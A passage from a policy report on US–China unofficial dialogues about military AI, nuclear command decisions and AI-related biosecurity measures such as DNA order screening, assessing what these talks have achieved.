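The first round took place in Beijing on 23 October 2019 and the second in Munich the following February, according to CISS (2022). The pandemic then forced the delegates online. Since 2023 they have met in Milan, Bali, Venice and Dubai, and several times in Munich. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds up to June 2026. More than 40 people attended the fourteenth, in Munich in February 2026, according to CISS (2026). That was about twice as many as attended the October 2021 round.

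Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, chaired the early rounds. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's former head of policy, now leads the American side. Some delegates are close to the armed forces. In 2022 the Chinese project lead was Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. At the tenth round, in Bali, a researcher from the Pentagon's National Defense University helped run the session on terminology, and Michael Sellitto of Anthropic spoke about AI companies (CISS, 2024). On the Chinese side, a pool of nearly 30 experts also meets between rounds. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, have paid for much of this work.

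The organisers kept the early meetings quiet and, Meserole recalls, published nothing for a few years, although CISS records that the experts presented preliminary findings in December 2020. Before the first rounds, each delegation wrote memos on agreed subjects. Meserole thinks the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If American officers believe that the Chinese don't understand these failures and will field unsafe systems quickly, they have a reason to cut corners. A Chinese memo that describes the failures correctly gives them less reason to do so. Meserole believes the memos helped delegates answer people who wanted to deploy military AI before it was ready, but he names no decision that changed as a result.

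Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designs war games, introduced scenarios to get the delegates away from prepared positions. She began with short hypothetical cases, such as an AI-enabled weapon that goes off by accident, and soon added one involving nuclear weapons. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country was at fault. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to stop an AI error from escalating into a wider war. The two delegations took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider learned from their choices what each side feared most.

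The subjects have changed. In Milan in September 2023, the delegates discussed drone swarms (CISS, 2023). The exercise in Munich in February 2025 was about AI in command and decision-making, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). In Dubai that November, the delegates practised responding to armed groups that use AI and to AI systems that behave inconsistently.

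Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cybersecurity, said he learned from the games that AI gives commanders better information faster but also creates uncertainty that can lead to escalation. He noticed that no player wanted to lose control of events. That is encouraging, but Schneider's players knew they were dealing with an accident, and in a real crisis the two governments would probably disagree about whether it was one.

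### Two glossaries

The delegates found early on that they used the same terms to mean different things. At the sixth round, in April 2022, they compared definitions of lethal autonomous weapons. They agreed that any use of force must comply with international law, but saw that countries could interpret compliance differently. A working group on terminology followed in 2023. Xiao Qian said its members were encouraged by the example of the five original nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks.

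The American experts published their definitions in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and the Chinese experts published theirs in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The two teams deliberately wrote parallel glossaries, because a single definition that everyone could accept might have hidden the disagreements they wanted to find, though Forrest calls the result a common glossary. The Americans took most of their entries from Pentagon documents, and the Chinese relied on military reference works, national standards and government papers. Neither set is official. In 2025 each team added nine terms about risk, chosen from 20 proposals, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Americans added one more in January 2026.

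Two of the 2024 entries show how far apart the meanings can be.

| Term | American entry | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator is able to override it | Either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". An unacceptable one is lethal, needs no human at any stage, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways people cannot predict |
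| Meaningful human control | Operators make conscious decisions with enough information to know they are acting lawfully; the weapon is tested and the operators are trained | Not an official military term. A human confirms at critical points, such as verifying the target and just before the strike |

If the two governments promised to ban autonomous weapons without defining them, China could deploy a weapon in good faith and the United States would accuse it of cheating. For example, an armed drone that finds its own targets, but that an operator can call back, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It is not an unacceptable one under the Chinese definition, because the operator can stop it. If a ban applied only to weapons with all five Chinese traits, it would cover almost no weapons that militaries would want to buy.

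Negotiators who know this can avoid the disputed word and describe the behaviour they want to prevent. In his reply to Sisson, for example, Kahl proposes that no weapon be fired during peacetime encounters between American and Chinese ships and aircraft unless a person has expressly authorised it.

Negotiators could also combine the two versions of meaningful human control into one rule. The Chinese entry names checkpoints that an investigator could look for in a weapon's records, but an officer who approves every target after a two-second glance would satisfy it. Sun Chenghao of CISS recognises this problem in his reply to Sisson, where he observes that the human role in many systems amounts to formal approval, with little real chance to intervene. The American entry excludes such an officer because it requires an informed decision, but an investigator would find it harder to prove what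 he knew. A joint rule could require approval at the Chinese checkpoints and list the information the officer must have on the screen each time.

Some of the differences are about interests, and better wording will not remove them. The Chinese entry on autonomous weapons comes from a government paper that warns against general bans because they might weaken countries' legitimate defences. The Chinese experts also had less official material. Schneider said in January 2025 that the United States had published its policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for similar documents from China. When a journalist asked the webinar panel how the two militaries' approaches differed, nobody answered at first, and then Schneider said none of them could speak for either military.

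### From principles to practice

INHR and CACDA's dialogue has focused more on testing weapons and investigating accidents. DefenseScoop described what appears to be the same series of meetings, although it did not name the organisers. Participants first proposed AI as a subject around 2018. When Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined around 2020, they were writing definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He remembers the two sides misunderstanding each other until they wrote down their definitions. For example, a Chinese speaker might say "platform" where an American would say "system".

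An unnamed former senior US official told DefenseScoop that the Chinese delegates preferred to begin with broad principles, and that the Americans used a role-play to show why these were not enough. In it, a weapon from Blue-Land or Green-Land hits the other country's plane and kills the pilot. The country that fired it insists that an algorithm made a mistake. The players quickly realised that neither the United States nor China would believe this, since a government that had attacked on purpose would offer the same excuse. The explanation would be credible only if safety standards were already known and the country had been open about how it tested the weapon. The official said this was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese".

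The delegates therefore moved on to standards for testing and evaluation, and also discussed what should happen after an accident. Neither military would let the other investigate its accidents, so each needs a reason to trust that its rival will look for the cause and keep the weapon out of service until the fault is fixed. The official thought a common procedure for such investigations could be one of the most practical results.

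In a tense exchange about error rates, a Chinese official, who may have been joking, suggested a safety level of 75 per cent. If each use of a weapon is independent, the chance of 20 uses without an accident is about 0.3 per cent at that level and about 82 per cent at a level of 99 per cent. Detail matters because the two officials could otherwise have agreed that weapons should be reliable without discovering that they disagreed about how reliable they should be.

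The group had turned to practical questions several years before it met in Thailand in May 2024. The Americans hoped to finalise their proposed test standards at the meeting. They had discussed their plans with Pentagon officials beforehand and intended to report back. Shanahan and the other official gave their interviews before they left, so the article does not cover what the meeting achieved.

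A document published later that year by CNAS, a Washington think tank, is probably the result. It presents model practices for testing military AI, which experts from the United States, China, Russia and other countries had discussed and revised for nearly two years (CNAS 2024). The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* came from a similar group of former officials and academics, and may be the code that Shanahan helped to write. There is no public evidence that the American or Chinese military has adopted either text. Weapons testers could use the texts without a treaty, but a Chinese accident investigator could reassure Washington only if both governments had agreed on the procedure in advance.

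### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most prominent result that anyone has credited to Track Two dialogues on AI. Shanahan told NPR that the agreement "was only possible" because of years of quiet Track Two talks on the subject. Kahl said he was proud that the presidents had endorsed a principle the Brookings–Tsinghua delegates had already agreed on. Forrest went further and traced the agreement to the glossary, although none of the American entries is about nuclear decisions.

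The best evidence for the claim is that the delegates' agreement was described more than half a year before the Lima meeting. In the spring of 2024, the American organisers wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the delegates had reached a common understanding that, among other things, humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. So the organisers did not invent the connection afterwards. The idea could also have reached both governments through Kahl's former colleagues at the Pentagon and Fu Ying's at the Chinese foreign ministry.

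None of these accounts identifies an official who got the idea from a delegate, and officials may instead have influenced the delegates. Chinese participants usually know what their government will let them say. If Beijing already thought that humans must control nuclear weapons, its experts could safely say so in the dialogue, and the Americans would have learned of an existing policy. The dialogue could still have helped by showing Washington that China would accept such a sentence. The last round before the Lima meeting took place in Venice in October. CISS (2024) reported that the delegates discussed disinformation and catastrophic AI risks in armed conflict, but it did not mention nuclear decisions.

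American support for the agreement can be explained without Track Two. The United States, Britain and France publicly committed to human control of nuclear weapons in 2022. *China US and other nations want limits on military AI* reports that the first version of an American declaration on military AI also called for a ban on AI control of these weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to make the same commitment. Crediting the dialogues with the agreement would therefore require evidence that they changed China's position.

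China had not gone as far, but in 2019 it joined the United States and 96 other countries in agreeing that humans must remain responsible for the use of autonomous weapons, according to SCMP's *China US see risks AI systems can bring*. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that China refused to sign the later American declaration, which more than 50 governments supported. China may have objected more to joining a text written in Washington than to human control. A joint statement by the two presidents as equals would have removed that objection.

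Official diplomacy could also have produced the sentence. The two governments had discussed AI in Geneva that May. Those talks produced no joint statement, and Ryan Hass said on a Brookings podcast that they were "shambolic" because the diplomats had not agreed beforehand what to discuss. Even so, officials on each side now knew whom to approach and had six months before the presidents met. In the report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun mentions the Geneva talks and the Lima statement but does not credit Track Two with either. He takes part in the dialogue and might have been expected to claim some credit for it, but a Chinese scholar also has good reason to leave the credit to his president.

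Neither government is known to have planned to let AI launch nuclear weapons, so the promise also didn't require either to give anything up. Such an agreement should take less persuasion. Supporters can answer that governments often fail to agree even on measures that demand little of them, especially about nuclear weapons, because nobody wants to propose a text that the other side will reject in public. Years of unofficial talks could have reduced that risk. This is a plausible account of how the dialogues helped, but it does not justify Shanahan's "only".

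Several kinds of document could settle the matter:

- *Drafts of the Lima text.* Dated drafts would show which government proposed the sentence and whether the other resisted.
- *Reports by Chinese delegates to their ministries.* Shanahan's case would be much stronger if a ministry was undecided or opposed, received such a report, and cited it when it changed its mind.
- *American debriefing notes.* These might show that US officials proposed the sentence because delegates had told them China would agree.
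- *Records of the Geneva talks.* If American diplomats proposed the sentence there and the Chinese took it home for approval, the official route would probably be enough to explain the agreement.

Most of these papers are likely to stay secret for decades. Interviewing the officials who negotiated the text would be quicker but less reliable. On present evidence, the dialogues probably made the statement easier to agree on, but the claim that it would have been impossible without them rests only on a participant's word.

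### What human control leaves open

The presidents did not say how either country could check that the other was keeping its word. Kahl explains that this would be hard because AI software for military use may sit on civilian networks, and because an observer can hardly tell which military drones or satellites run on AI. An inspection thorough enough to find out would also expose weaknesses that a spy could use. Lu draws a similar lesson from cyberspace, where governments agreed on norms of responsible behaviour, could not verify compliance, and ended up accusing one another of breaking them.

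The promise also covers only the decision to launch. A president bases that decision on reports from warning systems, intelligence analysts and advisers, and AI may shape all of those reports. Qi Haotian, a Chinese expert who wrote the chapter on military AI in the report by Xiao and colleagues, argues that the problem goes beyond who controls "the button", because AI is embedded at many points in large systems of people and machines.

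Suppose, for illustration, that during a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an enemy attack is under way. An AI warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time when there is none. If it sounds the alarm, the chance of a real attack is

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

About ten in eleven alarms are false. A president who knows this will wait for other evidence, but one who is told only that the system is 99 per cent accurate, and has a few minutes to decide, may order a launch. In both cases a human would have controlled the decision, as the two presidents promised.

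Nobody in the dialogue seems to expect a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems. Sun calls a ban unrealistic and says that both countries should also consider the benefits of AI. He suggests examining each step, from deployment to the final decision, to find where AI is most dangerous and agree on red lines there. He also suggests that the two governments encourage other nuclear powers to adopt the Lima principle. The delegates began to build on that principle in Dubai in November 2025, where they discussed AI and nuclear weapons, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

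Kahl suggests adding a more specific mutual promise not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command and communications. Unlike the Lima statement, this would protect the information that reaches a president. But Sun points out that many missiles, bombers and communications satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An American cyber unit that disabled a Chinese satellite in a conventional war might break the promise unintentionally, and Chinese commanders might think a nuclear attack was coming.

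How much leaders delegate to machines will also depend on how capable they think the machines are. Hass noticed that the Chinese delegates tended to be more doubtful about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking across most tasks. In January 2025, Lu did not believe that current methods would lead to it, though Xiao said that Chinese scientists disagreed strongly among themselves. Schneider thinks the definition matters less than when a government decides that AI is good enough to trust with strategic decisions. If Washington and Beijing decide this at different times, one may want exceptions to a promise that the other still takes literally.

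### Interest, trust and the sceptics

The conveners explain the dialogue's survival somewhat differently. Edelman credits mutual interest rather than trust. Xiao said in 2025 that the dialogue had met its original aims, which included building trust among the experts. Both can be right, because delegates who have met for years may trust one another while their governments do not. Xiao also admitted that political tension had limited their progress and that every new round of sanctions made it harder to meet. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), she accepts that the two countries may find it difficult to become partners in AI, but she still thinks they share a responsibility not to cause a disaster together.

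Edelman told the Brookings podcast that he understands the sceptics because he has worked in government. His answer to them, which is close to Ruhl's idea of diplomatic subsidy, is that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies. He says Track Two participants may have better ideas than diplomats, but does not claim that they have better access.

A sceptic can reply, however, that if both governments want to avoid an accidental war, their diplomats could agree on the easy measures themselves, and that scholars cannot change the conflicting interests that block the hard ones. Both governments declined to join an international declaration on responsible military AI. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes the American refusal mainly to a fear that international rules would slow the deployment of new systems and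 erode the country's lead. Guangyu Qiao-Franco, a political scientist at Radboud University, had doubted in 2023 that the two countries could go beyond what they had accepted internationally. The Lima statement went a little further by naming nuclear weapons, but it did not require either military to change what it was doing.

Qi would answer that a shared interest is not enough, because suspicion can still drive both sides to respond to each other's deployments. Governments also need procedures, which experts can design in advance. He proposes a communication channel used only to establish whether a dangerous AI malfunction is real, whether it is spreading, and whether someone has faked the signals. The two sides would exchange a few facts, such as the time, the systems affected and the steps taken to contain the problem, and leave blame for later. China-US Focus is doubtful about an AI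 hotline because earlier crisis lines between the two countries have worked badly. A narrower purpose might help, but the channel would still depend on officials in Beijing answering it.

The delegates have spent more of their recent meetings on non-military dangers. In February 2026 they discussed what "loss of control" means, how to rank AI risks, and how terrorists or criminals might misuse AI. These subjects are easier for rivals to discuss, since neither government wants such groups to have powerful weapons. In Yang's *Machine warfare is coming*, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute calls for pragmatic dialogue on AI in warfare because a global treaty is unlikely soon. Yet in June 2026 Sun advised the two governments to deepen the principles they already share on military AI, "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". If Chinese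 officials agree with him, American negotiators will have nobody in Beijing to talk to about the test standards and accident procedures that the experts have written.

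## AI and biosecurity

Biosecurity means keeping dangerous organisms, and the knowledge of how to make them, away from people who would use them to do harm. Organisers of US–China dialogues like the subject because the attackers they have in mind work for neither government. Xiao lists misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors first among the areas for the new official talks, and calls it "perhaps most promising". In his report for Founders Pledge, Ruhl imagines American experts who learn of a breakthrough in synthetic biology that would help terrorists but add nothing to what states can already do. They could warn their Chinese counterparts without giving up any advantage, and the Chinese would have good reason to listen.

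The argument has four premises:

1. AI could help a small group make a biological weapon that it could not make otherwise.
2. Weak safeguards in one country endanger the others.
3. Governments want to stop such weapons and do not want them for themselves.
4. Experts can discuss protection without teaching anyone how to do harm.

### How far the interests match

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting in Washington where more than 50 experts discussed the danger from AI. Several thought that chatbots and similar systems could give more people the knowledge to attempt a biological attack. Others worried that biological design tools, AI programs that help scientists design proteins and other biological molecules, might extend what experts can do. Nobody could say how large either effect was. Laboratory work depends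 on practical skill that is hard to learn from text, and the evidence goes out of date quickly. One participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and had tested models from 2022.

Governments can cooperate without first settling how much AI helps terrorists make biological weapons. A rule that makes DNA suppliers check their customers would also stop a competent terrorist who had never used AI.

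The premise about weak safeguards is easier to defend. Anyone can use an AI model that a developer in another country has released for download, and a contagious disease would spread beyond the place where an attacker released it, though a toxin might not. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reported that a participant at the first meeting of its multinational AIxBio Global Forum, which it opened in 2024, said that the benefits of AI would take investment "but the risks will come for free". Countries with no AI industry therefore have a stake in these safeguards too.

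It is much less certain that governments do not want biological weapons for themselves. Washington and Beijing both talk about terrorists. Xiao notes that American policy documents of June 2026 covered malicious uses of AI, and that the chair's statement at a Shanghai conference in July urged cooperation against terrorist groups that abuse it. But a design tool that extends what experts can do would be most useful to a state with good laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop or stockpile biological weapons but has no inspection system. The UN's disarmament chief told members in late 2025 that the treaty needed "a credible verification mechanism", according to CBW Events, a website that reports on the treaty's meetings. Without one, members continue to accuse each other of violations. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*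 reports that Russia used the members' 2022 conference to demand further investigation of its claims about biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which Ukraine and the United States strongly denied.

Governments may be able to cooperate on biosecurity even if some of them have secret biological weapons programmes. The United States and the Soviet Union both opposed the spread of nuclear weapons while they built thousands of their own, and a government with a secret biological programme would still not want terrorists to have biological weapons. It could safely make companies check private customers, because its own laboratories do not have to buy from those companies, but it would refuse to let foreigners inspect those laboratories.

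### The Soviet programme after 1972

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme into the largest in history. President Nixon had renounced such weapons for the United States, but Soviet decision-makers apparently thought this was a trick to disarm them while the Americans continued in secret. Ruhl bases this account on testimony from defectors, including Ken Alibek, who had helped run the Soviet programme. Alibek wrote that he saw defensive research at Fort Detrick, an army base in Maryland, as evidence of a larger offensive effort. Even if Soviet intelligence found no firm evidence of one, he recalled, "there could be no doubt that such work continued".

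Ruhl suggests that more exchange between experts, including information showing that the American work was defensive, might have prevented the tragedy. This is possible, but the case is difficult for supporters of Track Two.

One difficulty is that defensive and offensive work look alike, because protecting people from a disease requires studying the organism that causes it. A Soviet visitor to Fort Detrick would have seen sealed laboratories and dangerous microbes whether or not the Americans were making weapons somewhere else, so the visit would hardly have changed his estimate of their intentions. Alibek's remark also suggests that a lack of evidence did not reassure his colleagues. People who think this way would probably have seen a harmless laboratory and concluded that the weapons laboratory was better hidden.

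American and Soviet scientists were in regular contact when the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Pugwash scientists had spent years promoting, was signed the same year. Paul Doty, the leading American in their study group, was a biochemist. The scientists' good relations on nuclear arms did not restrain the Soviet government on biological weapons. Because the group worked on nuclear arms, its record does not prove that talks about biological defence would have failed.

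Moscow also could not have honestly reciprocated an invitation to Fort Detrick, because Americans touring the equivalent Soviet laboratories might have discovered the biological weapons programme. Soviet delegates would either not have known about the programme or have had to lie about it.

The Soviet leaders may not have been sincerely afraid. If the United States had given up biological weapons, the Soviet Union stood to gain an advantage by keeping them, and suspicion of Fort Detrick would have been a convenient justification. Alibek's testimony is better evidence of what people inside the programme believed than of why the leadership ordered it. Reassurance could have helped only if fear was a large part of the motive.

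Contact might have had a more limited effect. Repeated visits with access to staff, budgets and records could have given an argument to any Soviet official who already doubted the need for the programme, much as foreign contacts helped Soviet moderates in debates about missiles. But such visits amount to inspections, which neither government was offering. Western biologists might also have noticed that certain Soviet colleagues had stopped publishing or never came to conferences, which would have helped to expose the programme rather than prevent it.

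AI could cause the same problem again. Experts now advise governments to set up teams that test biological AI models for dangerous capabilities, so that developers can fix them. If a foreign intelligence agency learned that a secret government team was looking for harmful designs, it would have about as much reason for suspicion as Alibek had.

### The current dialogues

The dialogues on AI and biology mostly concentrate on non-state actors rather than state programmes. NTI's forum is broader than a US–China dialogue and has more than 25 members. Those named in NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* include Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, along with people from Google DeepMind, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, and universities in India, Jordan and Nigeria. Some of these members work for organisations that could adopt a safeguard without waiting for a government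 decision.

Two working groups, with more than 50 experts between them, began meeting online in autumn 2024. The group on design tools has a project to set standards for recording how people use them (Teran, *NTI*). A DNA supplier could consult such a record when judging what a customer was planning. The other group tracks new technical developments and studies how to assess the risks. In 2025, more than 35 experts signed a statement that grew out of the Forum, asking governments, companies, scientists and funders to develop safeguards. The signatories' employers did not endorse it (NTI, 2025). The Forum's work in 2026 has included two surveys of recent advances, the later of which included a warning that progress was outpacing governance.

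In August 2026 NTI and Concordia AI set up another group under the Forum, for people who test the biological capabilities of AI models in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes the problem the group is meant to solve. Two organisations can test the same model and report different scores because one set the model's reasoning effort to "high" and the other to "max". Testers do not always report this setting, so readers may not know about the difference. Even a reliable score may be a poor measure of danger. A model that does well on a test of biological knowledge adds little to the risk if an attacker still lacks materials, a laboratory or practical skill. Evidence that the model could help someone complete a step they would otherwise fail is more worrying.

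The group plans to write a common template for reporting results. It will also run an exercise in which each participant, given the same finding, decides what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. If their answers differ, they will try to find out whether they read the evidence differently, imagined different attackers, or had different thresholds for action. The exercise could show early whether a result that stops a release in one country would have no consequences in another.

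To prevent leaks, participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and may not share exact prompts, ways to bypass safeguards or laboratory instructions. This rule does much to meet the fourth premise, but it also prevents a tester who has found something alarming in an unreleased model from telling the group.

INHR and CACDA, whose main dialogue concerns military AI, held a session on AI and biological risks. Founders Pledge made or advised on a €115,000 grant for the session. A working group first met in May 2024 in Thailand and the United States. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop at the time that the Thailand meeting was "a stepping stone" to standards on biological and terrorist threats, like those the dialogue had drafted for testing weapons.

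The group's work led, 19 months later, to INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). Its 20 recommendations were informed by a dialogue with participants from 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Fourteen organisations endorsed them, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and St Petersburg State University. CACDA is not among them, and the document lists CNAS as co-host of the dialogue. Many of the recommendations are only to "consider" or "explore" something, and they fall well short of the standards the official had hoped for. One recommendation, which a government could carry out within weeks, is to name a single agency as its technical contact for other governments on AI and biology.

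CACDA did issue a similar text with NTI, after the two held a Track Two dialogue on biosecurity in Beijing in November 2025. The *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity* (NTI and CACDA, 2026), released the following February, reports "significant agreement" about the risks facing both countries. It calls for compulsory checks on DNA orders and says that nobody should ever create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature.

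The groups behind these texts overlap, so their shared conclusion is not fully independent. Five of the 14 organisations that endorsed INHR's recommendations also have people in NTI's forum, including both of the forum's named Chinese members. CACDA was a partner in both INHR's session and NTI's dialogue.

### The Tianjin guidelines

Before the dialogues on AI, American and Chinese scientists jointly produced the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists. The guidelines are ten principles for preventing the misuse of biological research in general.

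The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines grew out of a code of conduct for biologists that the Chinese government proposed in 2015, according to Tianjin University, whose scholars then drafted it. China and Pakistan submitted the draft to a conference of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2016. In January 2021, Tianjin University began turning it into an international text with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering. About 20 experts revised the drafts at online workshops that April and May. *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* says the drafters worked "in close liaison" with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. The IAP endorsed the text in July, while the two governments were quarrelling over the origins of Covid-19.

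China's ambassador circulated the guidelines at the United Nations in *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2021). Under the guidelines, scientists should know the laws on biological weapons, consider possible misuse at every stage of a project, and weigh the risks before publishing, and institutions should set up oversight. The guidelines include no method for judging a risky experiment and no consequences for someone who ignores them, which helps to explain why scientists from 21 countries could agree.

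The sponsors then wanted the convention's members to endorse the text at their conference in late 2022. InterAcademy Partnership's *Biological Weapons Convention should endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* argued for this by comparison with chemistry. The body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention had commissioned ethical guidelines in 2015, and professional associations built them into chemists' training with its support.

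The United States and many other countries supported endorsement, but the conference worked by consensus. Negotiators removed the guidelines from the final document, along with other popular proposals. CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) calls this "consensus by deletion". A working group of the treaty's members later took the matter up again. CBW Events reported that by late 2025 the American position had changed, and the US delegation could not accept a paragraph that endorsed these guidelines without mentioning any others. The group finished that year without an agreed report and was still meeting in August 2026.

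This is a partial success for Track Two. Within about six months, scholars took a Chinese proposal, found an American partner for it, and won the backing of the world's science academies. Officials had supplied the idea and followed the drafting, so the scientists hardly had to persuade them. Even with that advantage, the treaty conference did not approve the text, and a later American delegation was less willing to support it. The code's name may not have helped. China's foreign ministry presents the code as a Chinese initiative, and an American official who wants to deny Beijing a diplomatic victory can ask for other guidelines to appear beside it.

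The guidelines have been more useful outside the treaty. The International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology sent them to its members, and INHR cites them as a precedent for codes of conduct on AI and biology. But there is no good evidence yet that biologists who received them work differently.

### Screening orders for DNA

American and Chinese participants have both signed a more concrete proposal, which is to make checks on DNA orders compulsory. Researchers often buy made-to-order DNA from companies. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. An AI system can suggest a design, but someone still has to make it, and screening gives the supplier a chance to refuse the order.

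The dialogues did not have to persuade the American government, which had acted before INHR's recommendations or the NTI–CACDA statement appeared. The White House published a framework for screening in April 2024, and the National Institutes of Health announced related conditions for research it funds later that year. The two texts could therefore matter more in China, where a government considering its own rules can see that Chinese experts support such rules. CACDA and NTI ask for requirements "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", so neither country would have to accept rules written by the other. No Chinese decision has yet been publicly linked to the statement.

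A country that screens orders gains some protection even if its rival does nothing, so cooperation on screening is easier than restraint in an arms race. Suppose that nine out of ten suppliers screen, and that screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has an 81 per cent chance of being caught, but one who knows which supplier does not screen can order there and avoid detection. If the tenth supplier starts screening, the chance of being caught rises to 90 per cent for both. Most of the benefit against a well-informed attacker therefore comes from the last supplier to join, which may be in a country where few of the dialogue's participants have any influence.

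AI also makes screening harder because a design tool might produce a harmful sequence that does not resemble any known one. NTI's working group on design tools discussed checks on the tools' inputs and outputs. It found that researchers needed to do more work before they could judge harm from a protein's structure or predicted function. Several groups besides the DNA suppliers would have to act.

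| Who | What they could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DNA suppliers | Check sequences and customers | Checks cost money, and competitors may skip them |
| Makers of desktop DNA synthesisers | Build checks into the machines | Owners can make DNA without placing an order |
| Developers of biological design tools | Give the riskiest tools only to users they have vetted | They cannot recall a tool that people have already downloaded |
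| Laboratories and research funders | Buy only from suppliers that screen, and make this a condition of grants | Private buyers may not need the grants |
| Governments | Make the checks compulsory and punish evasion | Each government's rules cover only its own territory |

None of the actors in the table needs a treaty to start, and only governments need a law. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello (January 2026), proposes that developers sort their design tools by risk and ask users of the dangerous ones for more proof of legitimacy. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans managed access for its own AI platform and hopes its practices will become global norms. Scientists who want to use such a platform have to accept its conditions, whatever country they work in.

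Voluntary standards work less well where a safeguard costs companies business. INHR accepts that governments may need mandates when competition keeps firms from adopting good practice. It is more hesitant about AI models that anyone can download, and asks governments only to consider when limits might be appropriate. Since many of these models are Chinese, Beijing could agree entirely about the threat from terrorists and still resist a rule that would hurt its industry. Xiao describes the remaining obstacles to cooperation as "less technical than political", meaning mainly sanctions and hostile rhetoric, but commercial interests are also an obstacle.

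Screening has one advantage over the assurances that failed to calm the Soviet Union, which is that each government could check compliance without trusting the other's description of its intentions. An auditor could send suppliers in both countries harmless test orders that ought to trigger a refusal, and count how many they filled. This would show whether companies were following the rules, though it would reveal nothing about secret state laboratories.

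## Getting ideas from the dialogue to governments

Delegates may agree that DNA suppliers should check their customers, but they cannot order any supplier to do so. They have to reach people who can. Every mechanism described so far depends on this transfer of ideas to governments. Xiao calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and safety organisations have much of the latest knowledge about the risks of advanced AI, but only governments can make policy or manage a national crisis.

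### Kelman's three routes

Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist, organised off-the-record meetings between Israelis and Palestinians in the late twentieth century, and supporters credit the meetings with leading to the Oslo Accords. Founders Pledge, citing Jones's book, reports Kelman's view that unofficial meetings prepare for official ones in three ways. They develop people who may later negotiate, supply ideas for a negotiation, and help create a political climate in which governments can negotiate.

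Participants may carry ideas from a dialogue into government when they later take office. Henry Kissinger, the future US Secretary of State, attended several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s and noticed in 1966 that Soviet attitudes to China had soured. The next year he visited Prague at the invitation of Pugwash contacts. There Antonín Šnejdárek, who was involved in both Pugwash and Czech intelligence, told him that the Soviets feared a rapprochement between the United States and China. Kissinger became National Security Adviser in 1969, and the United States then pursued one. Ruhl, who relies on the historian Niall Ferguson for this account, doubts that Pugwash was decisive, because Kissinger knew the history of the European balance of power and the border fighting between the Soviet Union and China might have made the opportunity obvious to anyone in his job.

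Organisers could not have planned for Kissinger's move into government. His favoured candidate, Nelson Rockefeller, had lost to Richard Nixon, who then hired Kissinger anyway. In the AI dialogues, the best-known people have so far moved the other way, out of government. Kahl went from the Pentagon to the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. Beran also left government, and was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations when she spoke to KPBS. Former officials know how people in their old departments think, but they can negotiate for their country only if they return to office.

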